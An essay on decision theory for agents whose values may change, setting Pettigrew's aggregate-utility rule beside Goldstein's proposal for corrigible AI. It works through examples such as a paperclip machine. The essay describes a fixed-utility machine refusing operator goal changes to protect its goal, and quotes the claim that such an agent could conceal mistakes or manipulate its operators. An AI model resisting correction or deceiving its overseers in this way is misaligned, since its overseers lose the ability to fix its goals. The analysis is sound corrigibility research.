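# Aggregating the utilities of an agent's possible future selves, and what this implies about the agent's boundary

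## The problem of choosing when your goals may change

Decision theory studies how an agent, whether a person or a machine, should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. The standard theory picks the option that best serves the agent's values, given its beliefs about the world. In most everyday problems, those values stay the same. Someone who takes an umbrella because they dislike getting wet will still dislike it once they are outside. But some choices change what the agent values, and then it is unclear which values the theory should use.

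In *Aggregating Utilities for Corrigible AI [Feedback Draft]* (May 2023), the philosopher Simon Goldstein described an artificial case of this kind. A machine makes paperclips. Its utility function, the rule that gives each outcome a number according to how much the machine values it, awards 1 util (a unit of utility) per paperclip. The machine has made 500 paperclips and has one working period left. It can keep this utility function, which will lead it to make another 500 paperclips. Or it can accept a new one that awards 10 utils per staple and nothing for paperclips, which will lead it to make 500 staples instead.

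A self here means the agent at one time in one possible course of events, with the utility function it has then. The machine has three selves, and they score the two options as follows.

| | Present self (paperclips) | Future self that still wants paperclips | Future self that wants staples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the paperclip goal | 1000 | 1000 | 0 |
| Switch to the staple goal | 500 | 500 | 5000 |

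The first two columns match because the two selves share a utility function. The 5000 is 500 staples at 10 utils each. Two of the entries belong to selves that never exist in the scenario their row describes. If the machine keeps its goal, no staple-maker exists to assign the 0, and if it switches, no later paperclip-maker exists to assign the 500.

### Expected utility

The orthodox way to settle a choice under uncertainty is expected utility theory. Richard Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the book on which Goldstein builds, introduces it with a learner driver four weeks from the test. The driver has two acts to choose between, practising and not practising. Two states of the world matter, getting the licence and not getting it. (States must exclude one another and between them cover every possibility.) The driver has some degree of belief, from 0 to 1, in each state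 on the supposition that she practises, and some degree of belief in each on the supposition that she doesn't. She also has a utility for each combination of act and state. The value of an act is the average of its utilities across the states, weighted by those probabilities:

V(A) = Σ P(s | A) × U(A & s)

The sum runs over all states s. P(s | A) is the probability of s supposing that the agent performs act A, and U(A & s) is the utility of performing A in state s. A rational agent picks an act with the highest V, and if several tie it may pick any. Philosophers disagree about whether P should reflect what an act is evidence for or only what it causes. Goldstein uses the evidential reading for simplicity and Pettigrew leaves the matter open, but neither thinks the problem of changing goals depends on which reading is right.

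For the machine, a state has to describe the machine's own utility function at each time as well as the world outside. That gives two states, one in which it stays a paperclip-maker and one in which it becomes a staple-maker. If each act brings about the matching state for certain, the sum has a single term and the present self's values are the ones in the table. Goldstein also considers a less reliable machine whose acts have the intended effect nine times in ten. By the paperclip function, keeping the goal is then worth 0.9 × 1000 + 0.1 × 500 = 950, and trying to switch is worth 0.9 × 500 + 0.1 × 1000 = 550. (He enters 500 rather than 1000 for a switch that fails to take, which lowers the second figure to 500 and leaves the ranking alone.)

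Why should an agent take averages of this sort at all? John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the best-known answer in the 1940s. They considered choices between lotteries, each of which assigns a probability to every possible outcome, and laid down four axioms for an agent's preferences:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
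- Continuity: if B falls between A and C in the agent's ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to the agent as B.
- Independence: an agent that prefers A to B still prefers A to B when each comes mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third lottery.

They proved that an agent's preferences obey all four axioms if and only if it ranks lotteries as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. The agent need not represent this function internally, and the outcomes can be anything, including what happens to other people.

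The preferences don't fix the zero or the unit of the utility function. Multiplying the function by a positive constant and adding any constant leaves its ranking of lotteries unchanged. Pettigrew compares this with temperature. 20°C is twice 10°C numerically, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. Both scales are equally good, so the ratio reflects the choice of scale rather than the weather. Converting between scales preserves only the order of the temperatures and the relative size of the gaps between them, and the same is true of utilities.

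We can therefore compare the 1000 and the 500 in the first column of the table, because they come from the same utility function. The 5000 comes from the staple function, and dividing that whole function by ten would change the entry to 500 while describing the same preferences about staples. Any rule that compares the staple-maker's numbers with the paperclip-maker's needs a further reason to treat the two scales as one.

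Philosophers also disagree about what utilities measure. Realists, as Pettigrew uses the word, hold that an agent has desires of varying strength, that utilities measure those strengths, and that preferences follow from the agent's desires and beliefs. Constructivists start with preferences and treat utilities as a summary of them, which a theorem like von Neumann and Morgenstern's lets us write down. Pettigrew is a realist, partly because he wants a theory that people can deliberate with. When new evidence changes our beliefs or a new experience changes what we value, our preferences between options change afterwards.

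One reply is that the problem does not exist, because my present utilities already cover everything I value now, including how much consideration I want to give to my values at other times. Pettigrew, who credits the philosopher Sarah Moss with pressing him to address this point, grants that the reply would be correct for a constructivist. As a realist, he thinks people plainly do have values that change over their lives. He calls these values local and distinguishes them from the values a person should use to make a decision. A local utility function represents what one self values before it takes any other self's values into account. The realist still has to say how the utility function an agent uses to decide should depend on the local ones.

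### Why the machine refuses the change

A fixed-utility agent ranks every option, including changes to its own goals, by its present utility function. If the paperclip machine is of this type, only the first column of the table matters to its choice. Keeping the goal is worth 1000 and switching is worth 500, so it keeps the goal. Raising the rate from 10 utils a staple to 10,000 would make no difference, because the present function values only the 500 paperclips that would be made after a switch. The machine would agree to switch only if the offer included something it already wants, such as a guarantee that somebody else would make more than 500 extra paperclips.

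The machine refuses because it predicts that a later self that wants staples will make staples, and this reasoning requires no attachment to the goal itself. The LessWrong wiki page *Corrigibility* makes the same argument about a stamp collector. Altering it to prefer bottle caps would lead to a future with fewer stamps, which is a bad result according to its current preferences. The page adds that if the operators are mistaken about which utility function their agent has, an agent that learns of the mistake has a reason to conceal it, or to influence the operators to prefer the function it has. Whether every fixed-utility agent must protect its goals is disputed, but this machine would protect its goal when given this choice.

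Goldstein calls an AI corrigible if it lets humans change its goals, and he treats shutting the machine down as a special case. He wants corrigible machines because people will give machines complicated goals, will sometimes choose the wrong ones, and will then want a chance to fix the mistake. *Corrigibility* sets a more demanding standard: the agent must not interfere with what we would intuitively see as attempts to correct it, or to correct our mistakes in building it. A machine that talked its operators into giving it a new goal would meet Goldstein's one-line definition but not this standard, though he also regards such manipulation as a fault and spends much of the draft trying to prevent it. A still stronger version would have the machine rebuild its shutdown button if something destroyed it. The wiki page leaves that out of the main definition because people might prefer a machine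 that stays passive about its own shutdown.

Later definitions are more technical. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) describes corrigible goals as ones that allow changes requested through designated channels. In the same year, Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* constructed an agent whose utility has five separate components in strict order of priority, including deference and keeping the off switch within reach. All this work describes a machine that lets the people responsible for it change its goals or shut it down, which the fixed-utility paperclip machine does not do. Goldstein's remedy is to have the machine maximise a weighted average of its present and future utility functions, as Pettigrew recommends for people.

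### The same problem for a person

In Pettigrew's main example, a woman called Aneri has offers to train as a police officer and to be a conservation officer for her local council. She values conformity somewhat more than self-direction. The conservation job would suit her present values because it mostly consists of following protocols that committees have drawn up without her, but leaves a little room for self-direction. Police work leaves almost none, and she would find it frustrating with her present values. But she knows people tend to take on values that fit their work. If she joins the police, she will probably come to care more about conformity, and the job will then suit her new values very slightly better than the conservation job suits her present ones.

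If only her present values count, Aneri should take the conservation job, for the same reason that the machine keeps making paperclips. Pettigrew thinks the choice is more complicated, because although Aneri has good reason to want what she now values, people would be stuck in a kind of parochialism if it were never rational to leave their present values behind.

One way out is to deny that Aneri's values would change. Suppose you like lemon sorbet best at the start of the week and dark chocolate best at the end, and on Monday a friend offers to bring you ice cream on Friday. You should obviously ask for the chocolate. Pettigrew agrees that your values don't change in this case, because you value the pleasure of eating throughout and only the flavour that provides it changes. It is much harder to say what Aneri values throughout. The most natural candidate is getting whatever she endorses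 at the time, but Pettigrew has two objections to it. First, it makes changing one's values too easy, since Aneri ought to accept any change, however large, that would give her later self more of what it wanted. Second, it goes wrong about projects. He imagines a writer, Chinara, who will care intensely about having finished a novel for as long as she is writing it, and will stop caring once it is done. She never gets what she wants at the time she wants it, yet it would be odd to call her irrational for writing the book.

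Edna Ullmann-Margalit, one of the few philosophers to write on such choices before Pettigrew, came close to proposing that people defer to their preferences about their own preferences. This works well for someone who values only seriousness and wishes he valued frivolity a little too. Pettigrew objects that these higher-order preferences often change along with the preferences they are about. A person may now prefer to remain childless and approve of that preference, then later, as a parent, prefer parenthood and approve of that. The question of which self to consult then arises again for the higher-order preferences, and could recur indefinitely at higher levels.

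### The questions under the draft

*Corrigibility* lists Goldstein's draft as posted on 12 May 2023. He asked for feedback, and the post received seven comments, including his own replies. By then the proposal had gained two penalties meant to stop the machine from chasing easy goals. One is for sweetening, which means replacing a utility function with one that gives higher numbers for comparable work. The other is for actions that take a lot of effort, such as manipulating the operators.

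One reader asked whether a sufficiently smart and reflective agent of this kind, including its penalties, could be modelled as an ordinary utility maximiser with a more complicated utility function, and what that function would look like. The reader also asked whether such a model would require drawing the agent's boundary differently, "perhaps to include humans within", or giving the agent a "somewhat contrived" view of its own self.

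Goldstein answered yes to the question about utility maximisation. He said the agent can be thought of as having a complicated, non-corrigible utility function, which is the aggregate function he defines in the second section of the draft. He thought the contrast between "corrigible" and "non-corrigible" was "slightly verbal", because it depends on what one means by utility, and that the substantive question is whether the resulting AI is safer. The reader had also asked about geometric rationality, another approach to combining utilities. After a quick first look, Goldstein replied that it departs from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and that his own proposal does not, since it "just replaces the ordinary utility function with aggregated utility".

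His answer is clear, but it addresses a slightly easier question than the reader's. The aggregate function in his answer comes before either penalty in the draft, and the reader had asked about an agent with both. Under the effort penalty, the machine evaluates low-effort actions by the aggregate function and high-effort actions by its present function alone, and it is not obvious that a single utility function covers both.

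Goldstein wrote nothing about the boundary or the agent's idea of itself. He came closest when he agreed with another comment, which summarised the design as a machine with a utility-function input that humans can change over time, together with a probability distribution over what the humans will ask for. He added that an agent might behave this way without anyone having designed it to. On that description the humans are outside the machine and supply it with goals, so the boundary looks like the usual one. But the machine must also treat whatever later runs on those goals as itself, or it would have no reason to include the later utility function in its average. Goldstein did not explain what makes the staple-maker the same agent as the machine that made the paperclips.

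## Averaging the utilities of past, present and future selves

To average over its selves, an agent needs a list of them. Pettigrew gets this list for people by treating a person as a group. In his blog post *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he says that someone deciding whether to adopt a child should think of themselves as a corporate entity whose members are selves with different values, rather than as one unified person who chooses and then lives with the result. The decision then resembles other problems of judgement aggregation, such as combining many climate scientists' estimates into one or using many voters' rankings to choose a government.

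The book's title alludes to *Prudence for Changing Selves*, a 2006 paper by the philosopher Krister Bykvist that Pettigrew regards as the closest to his own project. Bykvist reviewed the book in the journal *Mind* (*Choosing for Changing Selves, by Richard Pettigrew*, 2021).

### The rule

Each state s fixes a possible world w_s, which covers how things are outside the agent, and a local utility function U_{s,i} for each time i in the agent's life. These functions score whole worlds, including what happens before and after time i. This is why the staple-maker gives the machine's first 500 paperclips a score of zero rather than no score.

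Each self in the state has a weight, α_{s,i}. No weight is negative, and the weights in a state sum to one. The aggregate utility of performing act A in state s is the weighted average of the utilities that the selves in s assign to the world of s:

U_G(A & s) = Σ α_{s,i} × U_{s,i}(A & w_s)

Here the sum runs over times. The agent then takes the expectation of this quantity across states, as in ordinary expected utility theory:

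V_G(A) = Σ P(s | A) × U_G(A & s)

P gives the agent's present credences, or degrees of belief. Pettigrew calls this the Aggregate Utility Solution. On his view, a rational agent picks an act with the highest V_G. If the present self has all the weight in every state, U_G is the present utility function, and the account reduces to the fixed-utility case.

The paperclip machine switches goals if it gives equal weight to its present and future selves. In the state where it keeps its goal, both selves assign 1000, so the average is 1000. In the state where it switches, the present self assigns 500 and the future self, a staple-maker, assigns 5000, so the average is 2750. The staple-maker's score of 0 for keeping the paperclip goal is not counted, because each state's average includes only the selves that exist in that state.

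Switching is still better over a wide range of unequal weights. If the present self has weight α, switching is worth 500α + 5000(1 − α), which is more than 1000 whenever α is below 8/9. For the less reliable machine, whose acts work nine times in ten, keeping is worth 0.9 × 1000 + 0.1 × 2750 = 1175 and switching is worth 0.9 × 2750 + 0.1 × 1000 = 2575, so switching is better there too. But these results depend on the rate of 10 utils a staple. At 1 util a staple, the average for switching would be 500, and the machine would keep making paperclips.

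Pettigrew works through Aneri's choice of career in the same way. In the past and at present she assigns 3 to police work and 5 to conservation work. If she takes the conservation job her values stay as they are, and her later self still assigns it 5. If she joins the police, her later self will assign police work 10. (It will also assign conservation work 1, but that number never enters the calculation.) For simplicity he gives her past self no weight, and gives her present self the same weight α in both states:

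- Police work is worth 3α + 10(1 − α).
- Conservation work is worth 5α + 5(1 − α) = 5.

Police work wins if α is below 5/7, and conservation work wins if α is above it. At exactly 5/7 she may choose either.

These numbers make police work look better than it does in his description of the case, where the gain in fit is very slight. If we replace 10 with 5.5, she should join the police only if her present self's weight is below 1/5. So when the gain in fit is small, the rule gives her a reason to abandon her present values only if she already gives them little weight.

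### Why the agent uses only its present beliefs

Aneri's beliefs will also change over her career, but the formula uses only her current ones. One might expect a rule that averages utilities across selves to average credences as well.

It would be a mistake to average your credences automatically with those of your future selves. Suppose a man has just eaten magic mushrooms and knows that in ten minutes he will be confident that he is floating in outer space. He has no reason to become even slightly more confident of it now. Pettigrew borrows a subtler case from the philosophers Michael Titelbaum and Matthew Kopec. You are one of ten people in a room who judge the same hypotheses on the same evidence by different methods. Nine of the ten always agree and are always right, but nobody can predict who the odd one out will be. Your method favours a hypothesis, so you are 90% confident in it.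 If you ask someone else at random and they are 10% confident, Bayes' theorem says your credence should fall to 50%, which happens to be the average of the two. But if they are also 90% confident, you know you are in the majority and your credence should rise to 100%, whereas averaging would leave it at 90%.

How an agent should respond to another self's belief depends on how good a guide to the truth that belief is, and the agent's present credences can already take this into account. By a theorem of probability, a person's credence in a claim equals the average of the credences they would have on learning each of their possible future credences, weighted by how likely they think each one is. Pettigrew points out that past and future credences have this feature too, so it can't single out the present ones. He thinks the difference between beliefs and values lies in their aims. All my selves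 are trying to believe what is true, so my present self can make its best attempt on behalf of them all. On the view he accepts, values have no such shared aim.

He supports this by comparing two groups. If I choose for people who want the same things but hold different beliefs, I can listen to everyone's opinion, update my own, and act on it. Somebody may think I got the facts wrong, but nobody can accuse me of unfairness. If the people want different things and I act on my own wants, they can complain that I ignored theirs, even if I carefully noted what they were.

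The comparison is persuasive to people who already think they owe something to their other selves. Someone who doesn't think so could accept everything Pettigrew says about credences and still choose by present utilities alone. Goldstein doesn't need the claim about fairness, because he isn't trying to be fair to the staple-maker. A designer can give later utility functions some weight just to keep the machine correctable.

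### The solutions Pettigrew rejects

One of the two solutions to Aneri's problem described earlier is to deny that her values change. Pettigrew calls this the Unchanging Utility Solution. It gave the wrong answer about Chinara's novel because its defenders value a life moment by moment, by how far each moment gives a person what they want at that moment. This problem doesn't arise if each self scores the whole life, because the selves that want the novel finished will give a high score to a life in which it is. Pettigrew says in a footnote that he has no objection to this version, which amounts to his own rule with equal weights.

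The Utility of Utility Solution, which is close to Ullmann-Margalit's proposal, is for people to defer to the values they would like to have. Pettigrew objects that this threatens a regress and that these higher-order values have no special authority. If I enjoy reality television and wish I enjoyed Handel, I can resolve the conflict either by learning to enjoy Handel or by dropping the wish. David Strohmaier (2021), reviewing *Choosing for Changing Selves* in *The Philosophical Quarterly*, finds the objections to the rejected solutions serious but suggests that higher-order utilities deserve more than three pages, especially since they come up again late in the book. That seems fair, since the objection shows that we needn't always defer to higher-order values, but an agent could still have reason to give more weight to selves whose values it approves of.

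Pettigrew thinks that the remaining rival to his own view, the One True Utility Solution, could handle every case. Its defenders hold that there is a single correct utility function and that a person's values are their best estimate of it. Someone who thinks the true value of being a soldier is equally likely to be 9 or 1 will value it at 5. On this view, a change in values is a change of opinion, and the person can treat it like any other. They adjust their present credences for whatever their future opinion is likely to reveal, then act on them.

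He rejects this solution because it requires too many facts about objective value. Most people would agree that the destruction of the world is objectively worse than a scratched finger, but the solution also requires a fact about whether a life among nature is better than a life among books, and exactly how much better. This objection has less force for a machine. Its designers could stipulate that the correct function is whatever its operators want, without holding any view about objective value. The machine would then treat a request for staples as evidence of what its operators want, and there would be no competing utility functions to average.

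### Why not average rankings or expected utilities?

An agent that does combine its selves' attitudes could combine any of three things: their preference rankings, their expected utilities, or the utilities underneath. Rankings are the easiest to obtain, but they face a famous obstacle. Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

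- If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- No single member's ranking always determines the group's.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how its members rank those two.

A fixed-utility agent breaks the second condition, since its present self always gets its way. Pettigrew thinks the third is implausible anyway, because the number of options someone ranks between two alternatives is a rough clue to how strongly they prefer one to the other. His main objection to rankings is that they leave out strength of preference, which he illustrates with two groups of three voters.

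| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group, option a | 10 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| First group, option b | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Second group, option a | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Second group, option b | 4 | 10 | 4 | 6 |

In both groups, the first and third voters prefer a and the second prefers b, so any method that uses only rankings must give the same result for both. But the average utility is higher for a in the first group and for b in the second.

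Expected utilities do carry information about strength of preference. It is harder to argue against averaging them, because this guarantees that the group never goes against a unanimous preference, whereas averaging credences and utilities separately doesn't. Pettigrew illustrates the difference with a couple, Isaak and Jeremy, choosing between two restaurants, Silvio's and Thai Garden. Each restaurant has two possible menus, and the couple know that either both will serve menu 1 or both will serve menu 2.

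| | Credence in menu 1 | Silvio's, menu 1 | Silvio's, menu 2 | Thai Garden, menu 1 | Thai Garden, menu 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaak | 10% | 3 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| Jeremy | 90% | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Average | 50% | 3.5 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 1.5 |

Isaak's expected utility is 2.1 for Silvio's and 1.9 for Thai Garden. Jeremy's is 3.7 for Silvio's and 2.9 for Thai Garden. Both prefer Silvio's, so every weighted average of their expected utilities favours Silvio's too. But if we first average their credences and their utilities, then calculate expected utility from those averages, Silvio's is worth 2.5 and Thai Garden is worth 4.

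Pettigrew accepts the second result. He thinks the couple's agreement is superficial. Isaak would much rather go to Thai Garden if it had menu 1, and agrees with his partner only because he is confident that it won't. Pettigrew compares them to two historians who work in different archives. Each has found one of two documents that together prove a controversial theory, but both doubt the theory because each thinks the other probably hasn't found theirs. He thinks we should combine people's reasons, where we have them, rather than the conclusions they drew separately. He also cites Philippe Mongin's theorem that, for many sets of individual preferences, no group preference that respects unanimity can come from maximising expected utility.

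Much of this conflict disappears for a single agent under Pettigrew's rule, because the rule applies one set of credences to all the agent's selves. If Isaak and Jeremy had had the same credences, averaging before taking expectations would have given the same result as averaging afterwards, provided the weights were the same in every state. But an agent may still choose an option that every one of its selves would have rejected, given that self's beliefs at the time.

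### The argument for a weighted average

An agent could also combine several utilities into one by using the median, or the geometric mean, which multiplies the numbers together and takes a root. Pettigrew defends the weighted average with the principle that the aggregate should lie no further from the individuals' attitudes than necessary, which he calls minimal mutilation. He imagines three friends who assign utilities to going to the cinema and to playing darts, and two candidates for their aggregate.

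| | Omar | Pepijn | Quentin | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cinema | 3 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Darts | 6 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Candidate B matches A on the cinema and is closer to all three friends on darts, so nobody has a reason to prefer A. If we plot the friends as points on a graph, they form a triangle, and the points in the triangle are exactly their weighted averages. Candidate A lies outside the triangle, while B lies inside it, with weights of 1/12 for Omar, 1/8 for Pepijn and 19/24 for Quentin.

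Bruno de Finetti proved that, in general, if a candidate is not a weighted average of the individuals, some alternative is closer to every one of them. For example, moving from a point outside the triangle to the nearest point in it brings you closer to all three corners. If the candidate is a weighted average, any alternative is further from at least one individual.

The theorem assumes that straight-line distance is the right way to measure how far apart two people's attitudes are. Pettigrew derives this measure, up to a choice of scale, from five conditions:

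- Extensionality: the distance depends on the pairs of numbers that two people assign, and not on which options those numbers belong to.
- Agreement invariance: adding an option on which they agree leaves the distance unchanged.
- Difference supervenience: with only one option, the distance depends only on the gap between their numbers and grows continuously with it.
- Separability: if two people are equally far from a third on some options, and one of them is closer on the rest, that person is closer overall.
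- The badness of order-reversing swaps: if I rank two options as you do, swapping my utilities for them takes me further from you. Where the gaps between the utilities are the same, two such swaps take me equally far.

Extensionality counts disagreement about an outcome that will almost certainly never happen as heavily as disagreement about a likely one. This may seem too strong, but it matters little, because the theorem still holds if we count some options more heavily than others. Doing so only stretches the graph.

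The condition about swaps matters much more. Without it, we could measure distance by adding up the absolute differences between two selves' utilities, instead of the squared differences used in straight-line distance, and the argument would fail. Suppose one self assigns 0 to each of two outcomes and another assigns 1 to each. An aggregate that assigns 1 to the first outcome and 0 to the second is not a weighted average of these selves, because any weighted average would give both outcomes the same number. Yet by absolute differences it is at a distance of 1 from each self, and since the selves are 2 apart, no aggregate can be closer than 1 to both.

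Reversing someone's ranking should plausibly count as moving away from them. It is less obvious that two reversals with equal gaps must increase the distance equally, and we need this part of the condition to derive squared differences. In Pettigrew's illustration, the sum of absolute differences between a person and her friend is 8 before any swap, 10 after one swap and 12 after a different one. The sum of squared differences rises from 18 to 42 in both cases. He asks us to find the second pattern more natural because the gaps are equal, but I can imagine a reasonable person having no view about it.

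The theorem also doesn't rule out using the geometric mean in the decision rule. In any one state, the agent uses a single number from each self, the utility that self assigns to that state's world. Any number between the lowest and the highest of these is a weighted average of them for some choice of weights. For example, Aneri's present and later selves assign 3 and 10 to police work. The geometric mean is about 5.5, which is also the ordinary weighted average when her present self has a weight of about 0.65. Excluding the geometric mean would require the weights to stay fixed from one state to the next, and Pettigrew lets them vary.

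The principle of minimal mutilation applies to beliefs as well as utilities, and he uses this to argue for expected utility theory. Suppose the agent has a counterpart for each possible state who knows that state is actual. Each counterpart values an act at its utility in that counterpart's state. The average of these values, weighted by the agent's credences, is the act's expected utility. An agent who accepts the principle therefore has the same argument for taking expectations as for averaging over selves.

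The drawback is that objections to averaging beliefs now count against the argument for averaging utilities. The best-known objection is that two events can be independent in each of two people's credences but dependent in the average of those credences. Pettigrew replies that independence in someone's credences isn't the same as their judging the events to be independent. Suppose I know that a coin has either a 10% or a 90% chance of landing heads on every toss, and that the tosses don't influence one another. If I think the two chances equally likely, my credence in heads on the second toss is 50% at the start, but rises to 82% once I see the first land heads, because that result is evidence of the coin's bias. The reply works, at least against the claim that averaging destroys a judgement everyone shared.

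Even if the argument succeeds, it leaves the weights open, as Susanne Burri stresses in her *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* (2022). In her example, Fernando now wants to commit a tenth of his pension to charity but knows that in retirement he will prefer to spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. The rule supports committing the money under some weights and refusing under others. Pettigrew suggests that it is reasonable, though not rationally required, to favour selves who are psychologically closer to the present one, which supports giving to charity. Burri then considers Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will want to give to charity later. The same reasoning supports committing to the portraits, although her later values seem morally better. Burri concludes that the rule serves mostly as a check on decisions people reach in some other way, and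 that no work in decision theory can do much better.

The averaging rule can exclude some choices. If Aneri's later self assigned police work a utility of only 4, no weights could raise its average above the 5 she gets from conservation work, so joining the police would be irrational. But in the version Pettigrew describes, the rule permits either career until someone specifies the weights.

### How finely to describe the states

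In ordinary expected utility theory, it doesn't matter how finely we divide up the possibilities. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella can consider rain and no rain, or split rain into heavy and light. The answer will be the same as long as the utility of rain is the average of the utilities of heavy and light rain, weighted by how likely each is if it rains. Matthias Hild showed in 2001 that the answer can depend on how we divide up the possibilities when we average credences and utilities across people. Philosophers call this partition sensitivity, and Pettigrew thinks his own rule has the same defect.

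His example is the choice of whether to adopt a child called Sophie. The prospective parent considers three times: now, in five years and in ten years. Not adopting has a utility of 1 at each time. Under a coarse description, the adoption can go only one way, and each self assigns a utility of 2 to being Sophie's parent. Adopting therefore has a utility of 2, which makes it the better choice.

A finer description distinguishes Sophie being an introvert from her being an extrovert. The parent currently thinks these equally likely and assigns utility 2 to being her parent in either case. In five years, he will have evidence that makes him 75% confident of one temperament, and he will assign 6 to being the parent of a child with that temperament and −10 to the alternative. By year ten, either his confidence and utilities will have reversed between the two temperaments, or he will be certain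 of the one he already thought more likely and will assign 2 to it and 0 to the other. At every stage, his expected utility for being Sophie's parent is 2, as it was under the coarser description. But when Pettigrew averages the three selves' utilities with equal weights within each of the eight possible histories and then takes the expectation, adopting gets 0, so not adopting is now the better option.

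The calculation contains a mistake, at least in the 2018 draft of the book. Pettigrew reaches 0 by assigning a total probability of 1/3 to histories in which the parent becomes certain of a temperament that Sophie doesn't have. Those histories have probability zero on the initial credences. With the corrected probabilities, the two histories in which the parent is certain and right have a probability of 1/3 each and an average utility of 10/3. The four in which the parent remains unsure share the remaining 1/3 and have an average utility of −2/3. Adopting is then worth 2/3 × 10/3 − 1/3 × 2/3 = 2, as it was under the coarse description.

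The defect is still real, as a simpler example of Pettigrew's shows. Maura and Noni can stay at home, which is worth 0 to both, or see a film called *Washington*. *Washington* is either a biopic, worth 3 to Maura and −5 to Noni, or a political drama, worth −5 to Maura and 3 to Noni. Each is 75% confident that it is the kind she likes. Under the coarse description, seeing the film is worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 5 = 1 to each of them, so they should go. Under the fine description, the average utility is −1 whichever kind of film it is, so they should stay at home.

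One person could be in the same position if her tastes and beliefs changed from Maura's to Noni's over time, but she would have to change her mind about the film without learning anything that justified it. This suggests that partition sensitivity is less widespread for changing selves than Pettigrew believes. The coarse and fine calculations must agree if every later self reaches its beliefs by updating the present ones on evidence, if this evidence includes what that self then wants, and if a self's weight never depends on anything it has yet to learn. Under these conditions, the utility the agent now expects a later self to have equals the average of what that self will expect. The calculations can disagree when beliefs drift without evidence, or when a self's weight depends on later events.

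Pettigrew replies by privileging one level of description. The states must specify everything that any past, present or possible future self cares about, so that adding detail would change no self's utilities. If all my selves care only about my own pleasure and pain, the states need to specify how much of each I experience, but not Mozart's height.

This fits his view that we should combine reasons before conclusions, and it gives a definite answer whenever such a level exists. But Hild constructed a pair of individuals whose joint preference reverses at every finer level of description, without end, so the reply gives no answer for them. For the paperclip machine the level is easy to find, because its states only have to specify the numbers of paperclips and staples. A machine that might receive any goal would need states that settle everything its operators could ask for. No real machine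 could list those states, so it would have to use coarser descriptions and rely on its later beliefs and weights behaving well enough to make that safe.

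## Common scales, weights and the pull towards easily satisfied goals

When both selves have equal weight, the paperclip machine switches goals because its later self would assign 5000 utils to the result. That number depends on the rate of 10 utils per staple, which is meaningless unless the two selves share a common scale, where one util represents the same amount of value to both.

### Putting two selves on one scale

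Economists face this difficulty when they compare how much different people gain from a policy. Pettigrew credits R. A. Briggs with first raising it for the selves of a single person, in 2015. Pettigrew starts from the standard way of measuring one self's utilities. We pick any number for the outcome she values least and any larger number for the one she values most. For each outcome in between, we find the gamble on those two that she considers equally good. If the extremes are 0 and 100, and she values a walk in the woods as much as a gamble with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, the walk has a utility of 70.

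The numbers for the extremes were arbitrary, so we must line up the two selves' scales before taking an average. Once we know where two outcomes that the later self values differently fall on the present self's scale, we can work out the rest of the later self's numbers.

The economist John Harsanyi hoped to find a common scale through empathy. Suppose Aneri can judge whether being her friend Ben with one outcome is better than being her friend Camille with another, and can compare gambles on such pairs. Her judgements then put Ben's and Camille's utilities on a single scale, and she could try the same with her own later selves. Pettigrew doubts that people can do this accurately in the cases that trouble them most. A man considering adoption would have to judge whether losing his job would be worse for him now than watching his child lose a job would be for him as a parent. The philosopher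 L. A. Paul has argued that we can't empathise in this way with the people we would become through such experiences.

The zero-one rule avoids the need for empathy by giving every self's worst outcome 0 and its best outcome 1. Pettigrew objects that this can change a person's utility for something even when they value it no differently. In his example, Michael keeps imagining more horrible ways for a life to go. Each new horror becomes the 0 on his scale, which raises his utility for everything else, including a lemon ice cream. Kimmy keeps imagining more wonderful lives, each of which becomes the 1 on her scale, so her utility for the same ice cream falls.

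Another proposal comes from work on moral uncertainty. Jacob Ross noticed that rights-based moral theories disagree about how bad violations are, but agree about outcomes without violations. Two such outcomes of unequal value can serve as fixed points for comparing the theories. Aneri might hope to use her enjoyment of chocolate and vanilla ice cream in the same way, since joining the police should change her attitude to conformity but not how much she likes either flavor.

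Unfortunately, a full description of any outcome includes her job. After she joins the police, she will value every outcome in which she is an officer more than she did before, and every outcome in which she works in conservation less, whatever she eats. A vaguer outcome such as "I eat chocolate ice cream" doesn't help, because its utility is an average over the lives in which she eats chocolate, weighted by how likely she thinks each life is. Once she is an officer, she is certain of her job, and she values that job more than she used to value either career. The utility of eating chocolate therefore goes up, although her taste for it hasn't changed.

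The difference that chocolate rather than vanilla makes to an otherwise identical life stays the same. This fixed interval gives both selves the same unit but doesn't determine the zero of the later self's scale. For a fixed group of people the zero wouldn't matter, because adding a constant to one person's utilities raises the average for every option equally, but it does matter when the choice determines who is in the group. Subtracting 4000 from every number the staple function assigns leaves its unit unchanged but turns the 5000 into 1000. Switching is then worth 750 instead of 2750, while keeping the paperclip goal is still worth 1000 because no staple-maker exists in that state, so the machine now refuses the change.

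Pettigrew's own solution, matching intervals, compares a change in utility over time with a difference in utility at one time. Say Aneri now assigns 3 to being an officer who eats chocolate and 2.5 to being an officer who eats vanilla. Later she judges that her utility for the life with chocolate has risen by as much as that earlier gap, so it is now 3.5. This judgement and a second one like it, about another outcome, together fix the zero and the unit of her later utility scale.

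He thinks it is reasonable to expect people to make such comparisons, since they don't have to judge the absolute strength of a desire by introspection. But Aneri needs the comparison before she joins the police, when the self who could make it doesn't yet exist. She has to predict what that self would say, which requires something close to the empathy he doubted. She could ask serving officers how their values changed, though they may misremember how strongly they once felt.

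A machine might have nothing of this kind. In Goldstein's example, the staple function's rate is whatever number the operators type in, so the designers also have to choose the common scale.

### Accepting sweet goals and refusing plain ones

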